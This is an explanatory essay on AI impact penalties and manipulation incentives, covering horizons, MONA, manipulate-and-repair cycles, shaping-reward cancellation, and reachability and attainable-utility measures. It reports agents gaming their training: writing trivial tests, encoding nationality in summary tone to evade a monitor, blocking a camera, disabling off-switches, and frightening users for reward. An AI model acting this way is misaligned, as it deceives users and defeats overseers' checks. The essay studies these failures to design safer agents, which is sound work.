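This is a problem for Silver and Sutton's suggestion that an agent could learn to avoid distressing people. Bob objects strongly for one step, and afterwards his reactions give the system positive feedback.

One could reply that Bob's first rating should be more negative when the horizon is longer. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and that this escalation has no natural end. Their answer applies to ratings that come from Bob. A designer who sets the penalty doesn't face this escalation and can scale the penalty with the horizon, if the horizon and the possible gain are known.

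The same numbers fit a digital personal trainer. A tired woman resents the first nudge to exercise, then feels energized and welcomes later ones. Many people would approve of this influence but object to what happened to Bob. The two examples are mathematically identical, though, so a one-time penalty large enough to prevent one would also prevent the other.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result, their Theorem 1. It assumes a finite problem with two cognitive states, original and influenced, in which the outcome of every action is certain. The person starts in the original state, and only a particular action in a particular reachable situation moves them to the influenced one. The theorem also assumes they can't return, so as stated it doesn't cover the example of Bob, who can recover. Suppose some policy, starting just after the influence, earns a higher long-run average reward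 from the influenced person than any policy can earn without ever influencing them. Then, over a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that is optimal for real-time reward influences the person.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the influence action and then maximizes reward. The route takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along it doesn't affect the long-run average. If the influenced person's average is higher by more than some margin ε, the policy's lead over each non-influencing policy eventually exceeds ε times the number of steps. This result generalizes the condition Hg > F and holds for any finite penalty from the initial objection. However, the proof doesn't establish how long the horizon must be, and with a large initial penalty and a small ε, it could be longer than any real deployment.

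### Clickbait, where patience helps

Making agents less patient can reduce the temptation of lasting gains, but it can also backfire. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a misleading headline earns a higher immediate reward than real news but leaves the reader disillusioned, which lowers later rewards. A system therefore serves clickbait if it looks only one step ahead, but chooses news if it plans over a longer horizon. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons in its recommender system.

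The arithmetic is reversed for a stunt that gives the assistant an extra 5 in reward today but takes away 1 on every later day. The stunt increases total discounted reward only when 5 > γ / (1 − γ), which means a discount factor below about 0.83. A designer could then prevent both the stunt and the lie with any γ between 0.83 and 0.99. If the stunt gave 200, preventing it would require a γ above 0.995, where the lie is already worthwhile, so no discount factor would prevent both.

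A longer horizon can also make new kinds of influence possible. An agent trained to maximize reward over 10 steps can't learn a scheme that takes 50. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen its horizon to eliminate clickbait, which lets it discover how to make users addicted. They also construct a small problem in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. Influence earns 1 on each step, while the alternative earns almost nothing on the first step and then alternates between 2 and 0. Real systems are unlikely to behave so erratically, but the example shows that neither shorter nor longer horizons are always safer.

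### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

A very short horizon does remove the incentive to tell the unforgetting user a lie. On the day itself the assistant gains 1 and loses 100, and the later reward doesn't count. The difficulty is that a short-sighted assistant also has no reason to do useful work that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way around this, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Training adjusts each action only for the reward on that step, but the reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

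score for an action = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control all of them.

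The experimenters compared ordinary training with MONA in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which they scored on those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests, and its measured reward rose while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

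The second environment included the kind of penalty this argument relies on. A language model summarized loan applications, then accepted or rejected each applicant based only on its summary. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. The model received +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

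Ordinary training pushed the score above that limit while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about 0.4 and also avoided the penalty, and changing the nationality did not affect it. The penalty was the same in both runs, so the difference came from whether the reward for the final decision could shape the earlier summary.

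The researchers varied the horizon directly in the third environment, a grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box, but the agent could block its view with one box and then push in both. Agents with longer horizons did this more often. A one-step agent with accurate approval pushed in a single box, as intended. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with heavy noise, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

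These results depend on an overseer who judges plans by something other than the reward they lead to. In another version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the approval was based on the result. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, this time to the frozen copy. The paper also proves that if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would collect, MONA produces a policy that is optimal for the original reward. For the assistant with γ = 0.995, that policy is to lie.

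Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer who gives the approval, for example by making an action look more promising than it is. If the assistant's user is also its overseer, a frightening story could raise the approval on the same day, and a one-step horizon wouldn't prevent that. It also wouldn't prevent flattery that wins approval within a single reply. Designers must also choose steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage.

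MONA's main drawback is that it can miss good strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues cite "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would probably not have learned it. They considered the method probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first, but expected the tradeoff to change once overseers could no longer rely on detecting reward hacking. Even then, the method removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour, since a short-sighted agent may still take the first step of a harmful plan if that step happens to earn immediate reward.

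## Policies that manipulate and then repair the damage

An agent can also profit from manipulation that brings only brief gains, if it can undo the effects that the penalty measures. Whether manipulating and then repairing the damage beats restraint depends largely on when the designer measures those effects.

### A cycle that earns more than honest work

Honest work again earns the assistant a reward of 1 per step. This time, the false story about lost files frightens the user into handing over many tasks at once, which earns the assistant 10 in a single step. The user then hands over nothing more until the assistant has calmed them down, which takes two steps and earns no reward. Suppose the user is then exactly as they were before the story, so the same story will work again.

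If the designer penalizes only the difference between the user's state at the start and end of the deployment, the assistant does best by repeating this three-step cycle. Over 300 steps, the cycle earns a reward of 1,000, while honest work earns 300. The final difference is zero in both cases, so no penalty weight can change the ranking. The deterrence condition fails because it requires every harmful policy to have some minimum measured harm, and this policy has none.

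The designer could instead subtract F for each act of manipulation. The cycle then earns (10 − F)/3 per step, which is more than 1 when F is below 7. At F = 6 the cycle earns 1.33 and is still optimal, but at F = 8 it earns 0.67 and honest work is better.

Another option is to subtract p for each step that begins with the user still frightened. Two steps of the cycle begin that way, so the cycle earns (10 − 2p)/3, and honest work earns more if p is above 3.5. With p = 4, the total penalty per cycle is 8, the same as with F = 8.

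These two penalties have different effects when the assistant improves. Suppose a later version can calm the user in one step. With p = 4, it earns (10 − 4)/2 = 3 per step and starts cycling again, even though the penalty is unchanged and the lie earns no more than before. Each fright is shorter, but the user is now frightened every two steps instead of every three. The table shows how large each penalty must be to make honest work the better policy.

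| Unpaid repair steps | Cycle's reward per step, no penalty | F must exceed | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 0 (repair within the same step) | 10 | 9 | No p is enough |

The last row describes an assistant that frightens the user in the morning and calms them by evening. No step begins with a frightened user, so the assistant never incurs p. A penalty per act works better, since an F above 9 deters the cycle however fast the repair is. But the F required also depends on the agent's abilities. If a better story earned 20 instead of 10, F would have to exceed 19 to deter the fastest version of the cycle.

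*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model talked people into believing a conspiracy theory more strongly. A corrective debriefing then lowered that belief by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. This suggests that a system able to mislead people could restore a measured belief within a conversation or so. Whether people recover as easily from a belief they have already acted on is a separate question.

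The figures in the table are long-run averages. Discounting makes the cycle harder to deter because the gain comes first and the unrewarded steps come later. At γ = 0.9, F must exceed about 7.3 for the assistant that needs two repair steps, and p must exceed about 4.3, so p = 4 is no longer enough. By contrast, when the user never forgot the lie, patient agents were the hard ones to deter.

Under the average-reward criterion, a policy that manipulates once, repairs the damage and works honestly from then on ties with restraint however large F is, just as deleting the files once did. Bias optimality would break this tie in favour of restraint once F exceeds 7.

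### Displacement and distance travelled

Displacement is the gap between where something starts and where it finishes. A person who walks around the block covers some distance but has zero displacement. A penalty on displacement is the same for every path between the same two endpoints, so it can't deter harm that the agent undoes along the way.

An alignment researcher made this point in a comment on an informal post about HCH as a measure of manipulation. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A person answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how that same person would answer with the help of such a machine. The person can in effect consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. HCH is meant to capture what someone would conclude after far more thought than they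 could manage alone.

The post looked for a definition of manipulation that would still let an AI system tell people things. A crude measure of influence would penalize every useful report, because a useful report changes what people do. The proposal was to compare two sets of answers:

HCH(q) after action a ≈ HCH(x, q) after no action

Here q is a question from a fixed range, and x is a piece of information. The left side is the idealized person's answer to q after the AI has taken its action. The right side is their answer if the AI does nothing and they read x first. If the answers nearly match across the whole range, the action has influenced the person about as much as giving them x would have. The assistant could then tell its user that a file really is damaged without this counting as manipulation. According to the post, x might itself be manipulative, but the approach was meant to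 at least limit manipulation to what a text can do.

The comment raised two problems. First, an action might change the answers only slightly but greatly change what happens when people act on them. Second, an AI optimizing against this measure might do best to manipulate people heavily, put their resources to some other use, and then coerce them into answering the questions as they naturally would have, which would keep the measured influence close to zero. The commenter suggested that impact may be more like "distance traveled" than displacement.

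Someone replying in the same discussion accepted this as an important objection to low-impact penalties in general, and proposed addressing the first problem by adding questions about whether the person approves of the AI's policy. These questions seem unlikely to help with the second problem, since a person can also be coerced into voicing approval. Someone else asked where x comes from, which raises the same difficulty, because if any x will do, an AI that could have persuaded a person by argument might instead pull a gun on them, as long as the person ends up in the same state.

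A fair objection is that people never return exactly to where they were. The user remembers being frightened, so a distance that includes memories would penalize the cycle of manipulation and repair. In an MDP, a designer can make this exact by adding to the state a counter of how often the assistant has lied. But the penalty then depends on the counter, and to keep it the designer must detect each lie as it happens. A distance that includes all memories would also penalize honest work, which the user remembers too, and it would reward an agent for making people forget.

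### Why the charges can cancel out

It may seem that measuring at every step would solve the problem. Let d be the distance between the user's present state and their original one. A designer could charge the assistant whenever it increases this distance and give a refund whenever it reduces it:

penalty on each step = γ × d(next state) − d(present state)

The factor γ is there because the next state lies one step further into the future. Written out with the discounting for later steps, and with d(0) as the distance at the start, the first three penalties are

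γd(1) − d(0)

γ²d(2) − γd(1)

γ³d(3) − γ²d(2)

The positive term on each line cancels the negative term on the line below, so after N steps only γᴺd(N) − d(0) is left. If the distance has an upper limit and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero as N grows, and the total over an infinite future is −d(0). This total is the same for every policy because the agent had no influence over where it started. Increasing λ therefore changes every policy's score by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

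Suppose the lie moves the user a distance of 2, and each of two repair steps brings them back by 1. At γ = 0.9, the penalties on the three steps are 1.8, −1.1 and −1. Discounted to the first step, they are 1.8, −0.99 and −0.81, which add up to zero.

The assistant avoids a net penalty even if it never repairs the damage. If it leaves the user frightened forever, it incurs a penalty of 1.8 on the first step and −0.2 on every later step, because 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. The discounted later penalties add up to −1.8, which cancels the first. So in this setting the penalty deters neither permanent nor temporary damage. Adding a count of lies to the distance d would not help, because the sum cancels whatever d measures.

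This cancellation is well known in reinforcement learning, where it is usually welcome. Researchers often add extra rewards, called shaping rewards, to help an agent learn faster without changing which policy is best. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that the best policy stays the same if the extra reward is γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state), where Φ, the "potential", is any function that gives each state a number. The penalty above has this form, with −λd as the potential.

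In the slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) uses a bicycle example to explain why this is desirable. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it was rewarded for the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. If the reward comes from a potential, the agent loses by riding away what it earned by riding towards the goal, so a full circle gains it nothing. Manipulating and then repairing the damage is also a loop, so a penalty that comes from a potential cancels out over the full cycle and does not deter the agent.

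*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also states a converse in its abstract. Any other transformation, apart from rescaling the rewards, may lead to policies that are suboptimal for the original task, unless one assumes more about the MDP. This is a warning for someone who wants to speed up learning, but a designer who wants restraint needs a transformation that changes which policy is optimal, because the best policy for the original task is the one that manipulates.

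### When only the ending counts

If the task ends after N steps, the term γᴺd(N) does not vanish, and the agent's choices affect it. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which an agent can finish in one of two states. One earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the last step is worth 100 + 10γ in the first case and 1,000γ in the second. The agent therefore prefers the state that earns nothing whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

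Grześ treats this as a fault and removes it by setting the potential of the last state to zero. But in a penalty for harm, the last state's term is the only part that can affect behaviour, so copying this fix would remove the deterrent. Even without the fix, discounting can make the term tiny. At γ = 0.99 and N = 1,000, the term counts for about 0.00004 of its undiscounted value, while a lie on the first day counts in full.

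In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) studied "distance-impact penalties", extra reward terms based on a measure of distance between states. They proved that the total penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. The penalties are easy to add to standard learning algorithms, and in a range of grid worlds, small simulated environments made of squares, they prevented side effects while letting the agent complete its task.

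A penalty should behave this way for a robot that moves the chairs to sweep the floor and then puts them back. But the same theorem means that an assistant with no final impact gets the same penalty whether it worked honestly or frightened and calmed its user a hundred times. The grid-world results are evidence about damage that remains at the end, which is the concern in most side-effect problems. They give little reason to expect restraint from an agent that can benefit from temporary harm.

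### Charging for each harmful act

The most direct response to these policies is to penalize what the agent does along the way, because some harm leaves no trace in the final state. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared two automatic judges of what AI agents had done on computers. One read the record of the agent's actions and messages, and the other inspected the state in which the agent left the machine. Of the 127 harms on which both gave a verdict, the judge that read the record caught 10 that the other missed. In eight of those 10, the harm was obeying an instruction that the agent should have refused, and the machine's state was unchanged.

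But the judge inspecting the final state caught 33 harms that the other judge missed, and both missed another 18. So a designer who checked the path instead of the final state would probably lose more than they gained, at least on tasks like these. *The Troy Moment* (2026), a study of agents facing impossible tasks, likewise recommends examining how an agent reached its decisions as well as the outcome, because some runs "merely happen to terminate safely".

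Penalizing individual actions during training can work when a program can recognize the bad ones. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) consider agents that make phone calls for people and should not call outside business hours or keep calling someone who does not answer. Breaking such rules often makes success more likely, so a reward for the outcome alone would not discourage it. Their method keeps that reward and attaches a penalty to each action that a fixed set of rules flags.

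In one test, a small language model was trained to carry out tasks with real computer commands and penalized for destructive ones, such as deleting a database. It averaged 0.66 violations per task with the penalty and 3.71 without it. It solved about 10% of the tasks with the penalty and 12% without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The penalized model also took about three times as many productive actions, so it had not become passive. These success rates are too low to show much about how the penalty would affect a competent agent's performance, though the model also kept a high success rate on simpler simulated tasks.

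The approach has two drawbacks. When Li and Shi removed the reward for the outcome and left only the penalty, task success fell to zero in every run, because the surest way to avoid bad actions is to take none. They also found the penalty unreliable without some help, including credit for the compliant action and a few demonstrations of good behaviour. The larger drawback is that somebody has to write the rules. A program can recognize a command that deletes a database, but nobody has an equally dependable test for a misleading story.

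A designer without such a test might penalize the total distance travelled, counting every change in d in either direction. The lie moves the user by 2 and the repair moves them back by 2, so each three-step cycle covers a distance of 4. With a penalty of c per unit, the cycle earns (10 − 4c)/3 per step, so honest work is better when c is above 1.75.

Unfortunately, this penalizes repair as much as damage. An assistant that has frightened its user by accident receives a further penalty of 2c if it calms them down, and no further penalty if it leaves them frightened. *Worrying about the Vase*, a post about impact measures, makes a similar objection to a measure based on the distance between particles, which would penalize saving a vase as much as breaking one.

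Penalizing only increases in the distance avoids this, but gives the assistant no reason to repair the damage. Krakovna and colleagues describe a design with a related property. It penalizes the agent once for each change, when the agent collects the reward, so the agent has no incentive to reverse the change later.

A partial refund would restore that incentive. If the penalty for the lie is 20 and a full repair refunds 10, each cycle carries a net penalty of 10, which is more than the 9 needed to deter even the fastest cycle. An assistant that frightens the user by accident still gains by repairing the damage. But if the formula misses a manipulation, the assistant avoids the penalty and can still collect the refund for repairing damage it caused, on top of the 10 it gains from the rush of tasks.

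### Charging for as long as the harm lasts

A penalty on the harmful condition, such as p, has two advantages. Applying it requires recognizing only that a user is frightened, not that the assistant lied, and it gives an assistant that has caused harm by accident a reason to repair it quickly.

The main drawback, shown in the table, is that p has to rise as repair gets faster. A designer who knows the shortest possible repair time can set p in advance, but this requires predicting what a more capable version of the assistant will be able to do. Measuring more often also helps. Hourly checks on the user would catch the morning's fright, which daily checks miss. They may still miss a shorter fright, though, and frequent checks on someone's state of mind are intrusive.

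The penalty also applies to honest bad news. If the files really are at risk and the assistant warns the user, the user may worry for two steps, which lowers the assistant's reward by 8 at p = 4. Unless the warning adds at least that much reward elsewhere, the assistant does better to keep quiet. To avoid this, the formula would have to distinguish fear caused by a true report from fear caused by a false one, so the designer would again need a test for manipulation.

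### Accepting repair where it leaves no harm

One could also argue that some of these policies are acceptable. Useful work often involves temporary changes, and a rule against all of them would forbid surgery and most plumbing repairs. Weld and Etzioni's "restore" constraint allows such changes and requires only that the agent undo them by the time it finishes.

Deciding which repairs to welcome is hard. Lindner and colleagues, in a presentation of their work on impact penalties, separate two cases by what the agent is undoing. They consider it undesirable to undo a consequence of completing the task, as when an agent earns a reward for saving a vase and then breaks it, but desirable to undo a change that was only a means to the task, such as by putting back the chairs. By this test, calming the frightened user is desirable, because the fright was a means to getting more tasks. That is the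 right verdict once the user has been frightened, but the test doesn't address whether the agent should have frightened the user in the first place.

Accepting repair also means trusting the measurement used to confirm it. The user may have cancelled a trip or quarrelled with a colleague while they believed the story, and a formula that compares only their beliefs before and after would miss both. Other ways to restore a measured quantity may be worse. *low impact versus low side effects*, a post on how to choose the state of the world that an AI should aim for, warns that the easiest way to get closer to that state might be to take control of everyone's brains, which would score badly on a few variables but well on all the others.

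An agent may also be interrupted before it finishes the repair. If there is a 1% chance after each step that somebody switches the assistant off, about 2% of its three-step rounds would leave the user frightened for good. Because of this risk, a penalty on the final difference can make the cycle worse than honest work, but the penalty for leaving the user frightened must exceed about 350. For the assistant that needs only one step to calm the user, it must exceed about 800.

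## Measuring impact against a baseline

So far the measured harm has been a number given in advance, such as one unit for a lie or a distance d from the user's original state. A general penalty needs a formula to compute this number in situations the designer didn't anticipate. Most impact measures compute it from how far the world's actual state deviates from a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues treat the baseline and the measure of deviation as two separate choices.

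### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. It works well as long as only the agent changes anything. But if a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats it, so the agent has a reason to take the dish away first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. Similarly, a user who reads the news no longer believes exactly what they believed on the first day, and a penalty for that difference would give the assistant a reason to keep the news from them.

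The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined an agent that nobody had switched on, while later work mostly uses a "no-op", an action that does nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. This baseline causes a problem when the task is to prevent something. An agent might earn a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls. Once the agent has lifted it, the vase is whole in the actual world but broken in the baseline. The agent incurs a penalty for that difference on every later step, so it scores highest by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting.

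*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. This baseline is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The penalty counts each change once, on the step when the agent makes it.

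On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, doing nothing would not have saved it. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, in which a model of the world simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The formula then compares the two futures.

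In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, and the only measured ability is staying on. Without rollouts, disabling the switch on the first step incurs a penalty of just 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it on the next step. If the penalty were measured against an actual shutdown, it would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor they used.

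Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, and point out that doing nothing is unsafe for an agent driving on a highway. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, say it should represent only what happens by default, so that the agent isn't blamed for outcomes it did not cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) likewise describes these baselines as reference points for measuring impact, not standards of performance. When the default is unsafe, the penalty can miss side effects. On a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so an agent with a stepwise baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the car would have crashed under the baseline anyway.

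### The penalty for a broken vase

The simplest deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. Let R(x; y) stand for how reachable state y is from state x:

R(x; y) = expected value of γ_r^N on the best route

N is the number of steps the route takes, and γ_r is a discount factor for reachability, of at most 1. At γ_r = 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The "unreachability" measure is 1 − R(actual; baseline). Its weakness is that every irreversible act gets the maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Once an agent has done something irreversible for its task, such as breaking eggs for an omelette, further damage adds nothing to the penalty.

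Relative reachability fixes this by looking at all the states in the set S of possible states:

d_RR = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s, so the measure is the average loss of reachability. Gains count as zero.

Suppose there are two rooms, A and B, with a vase in the doorway. The agent can change rooms in one step without touching the vase. It can also break the vase in one step from either room, but can't repair it. The agent breaks the vase while in room A, and the baseline is doing nothing. At γ_r = 0.9, the reachabilities are as follows.

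| State to reach | From the baseline | After breaking the vase | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, vase whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Room B, vase whole | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Room A, vase broken | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Room B, vase broken | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |

The losses add up to 1.9, and dividing by four states gives a penalty of 0.475 before weighting by λ. Walking into room B with the vase intact would give 0.0475, because two of the states would be one step further away. With γ_r = 1, the two penalties are 0.5 and 0, because actions the agent can reverse don't reduce reachability when there is no discounting.

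Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could collect under R_i if it took action a in state s and then pursued R_i as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the formulas of Turner and colleagues are

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

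SCALE(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

score = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY / SCALE

An agent in the same rooms might have two auxiliary goals, with γ = 0.9. The first gives a reward of 1 on each step that begins with the vase whole. The agent can earn a discounted total of 10 if it does nothing this step but only 1 if it breaks the vase, a difference of 9. The second gives a reward of 1 on each step that begins in room B. From room A, that goal is worth 8.1 whether the agent idles or breaks the vase this step, so the difference is 0. PENALTY is 9 and SCALE is 18.1, a ratio of about 0.50. At the paper's default λ of 0.67, breaking the vase lowers the agent's score by about 0.33.

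AUP uses the absolute value of the change in the agent's abilities, so it penalizes gains as well as losses. This matters because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes more able to pursue almost any goal, and a measure that counted only losses would not penalize that. However, penalizing gains also gives the agent less reason to make changes that people would welcome.

Turner and colleagues found that five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent side effects in their small grid worlds. They conclude that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. That seems right when a crate stuck in a corner of a tiny room blocks the agent's movements. It is less clear that an agent's ability to achieve random goals would change with what a user believes about some lost files.

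### What the conveyor belts showed

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and deviation measure in small grid worlds. In the sushi world, the agent got a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which it could do equally fast whether or not it took the dish off the belt. In the vase world, it got a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and each episode lasted 20 steps. In a third world, a box blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer path and push it to a place where it could still be moved. The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and each result is an average over 20 runs.

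| Penalty | Sushi belt | Vase belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mostly correct | Correct | Pushes it into the corner |
| Unreachability, stepwise inaction | Correct | Correct | Pushes it into the corner |
| Relative reachability, starting state | Takes the sushi | Correct | Correct |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ_r = 0.99 | Correct | Puts the vase back | Correct |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ_r = 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
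| Relative reachability, stepwise inaction | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The attainable-utility measure gave much the same pattern. With no penalty, the agents scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi belt and 0.98 on the vase belt, so in these two worlds the penalty itself caused the bad behaviour. The undiscounted version avoided offsetting because lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. When the researchers counted gains as well as losses, lifting the vase did incur a penalty, and the offsetting returned.

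These results are best read as a test of incentives, because the researchers chose the weight λ for each penalty that performed best on a hidden score of what the designer really wanted. A designer would not have this score in practice. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a heavy weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues reply that a single reduction may turn an idle agent into an unsafe one.

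Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in their own five grid worlds, changing one part of AUP at a time. The full version, with the stepwise baseline, rollouts and the absolute value, passed all five tests. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the vase back on the belt. With the starting-state baseline, it stopped a pallet that was already moving toward a person, which counts as interference in that test. When the penalty counted only losses, the agent disabled its off-switch. Krakovna and colleagues also found that measures counting only losses led agents to disable the switch under the inaction baseline. The two teams' results differ for the starting-state baseline, which kept agents from disabling the switch in Krakovna's experiments but not in Turner's.

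### Delayed harm and useful repairs

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a case where the stepwise baseline, which otherwise looks best, fails even with rollouts. An agent has to go to the store, so it opens the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it doesn't remove this penalty. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open incurs no further penalty. Under AUP, closing the door could even incur a second penalty, because saving the vase changes what the agent can achieve.

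The inaction baseline handles this well. If the agent had never acted, the door would be shut and the vase whole, so the agent reduces its penalty by closing the door. But closing the door is offsetting, just like putting the rescued vase back on the belt, so a baseline that permits one also permits the other. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both. The two actions differ because putting the vase back undoes the point of the agent's task, while closing the door undoes only a means to it. The same distinction applies to calming a frightened user.

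Krakovna and colleagues propose using the inaction baseline and leaving that distinction to the task reward. The designer would give a reward of 1 for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of a single reward for lifting it off the belt. The agent then keeps the vase safe as long as the penalty for doing so is less than 1 per step. They argue that this is reasonable to ask of a designer, who can't list everything the agent should leave alone but should be able to specify what the task is meant to achieve.

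Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent accept other side effects in the rewarded states. Second, many tasks, including the assistant's, have no finished state and instead give the agent rewards along the way. Third, an agent that keeps receiving rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off. They consider offsetting an unsolved problem and suggest using a causal model of the task to let the agent undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal.

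They also criticize the rollouts, in which the agent takes its present action and then never acts again, so an agent about to jump would be judged as though it could not prepare to land. Chaotic environments are a harder problem. If a small movement eventually changes the weather, every action leads to a world very different from the baseline. A heavy penalty then stops the agent from acting at all, while a light one may allow real damage. Better prediction makes this worse, because a more capable agent can trace more of the consequences of each movement.

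### Deriving a penalty from future tasks

The designs so far are based on intuition and a few test cases. The 2020 paper tries to derive a penalty from why side effects matter, which is that people may want something else done in the same place afterwards. It models the agent's work as a known task followed by a second task, which is to reach a state chosen at random from all possible states. Breaking a vase makes any later task that needs the vase impossible. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for each state it visits, proportional to the average of γ^N over all possible goals, where N is the number of steps it would need to reach the goal from that state.

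By itself this extra reward causes interference, since an agent that takes the sushi keeps more future tasks possible. Krakovna and colleagues define the problem precisely. Set the reward for the current task to zero. If some policy then earns more extra reward than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. Their remedy adds an imaginary reference agent, which starts the second task from the baseline state and needs N′ steps. The reward for a goal becomes

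γ^max(N, N′)

so the real agent gains nothing by being able to reach a goal sooner than the reference agent could.

They prove that this removes every incentive to interfere when the outcome of each action is certain. Because the larger of N and N′ is never smaller than N′, no policy can earn more extra reward than the baseline policy. In that setting, the method also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which gives that older measure a justification it had lacked.

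The result assumes that somebody supplies the baseline policy, and it does not extend easily to environments with randomness. Suppose a person who walks into the room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person knocks it over, but it should not break the vase itself the other 90% of the time. The formula would have to compare the agent's effects with what this particular person was going to do, which the paper can determine only in a simulation.

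In grid worlds, the version without the reference agent took the sushi in every episode, while the version with it never did. Neither version damaged the vase or the box, and neither left boxes stuck in a two-box puzzle where an ordinary agent did. The researchers chose the largest weight that still let the agent finish its task. They did not use a hidden score to choose it, so this is better evidence than the earlier tests. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In a three-box puzzle too large for the exact method, it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no penalty.

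### Deriving a penalty from later correction

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider a designer who has written an imperfect reward and will correct it later. In their "delayed specification" game, the agent at first knows only the probability of each possible reward function. At a random time, the designer reveals the true one, and the agent pursues it from then on. They prove that the best policy before the correction trades off the average reward collected until then against the agent's ability to do well afterward under whichever reward turns out to be true.

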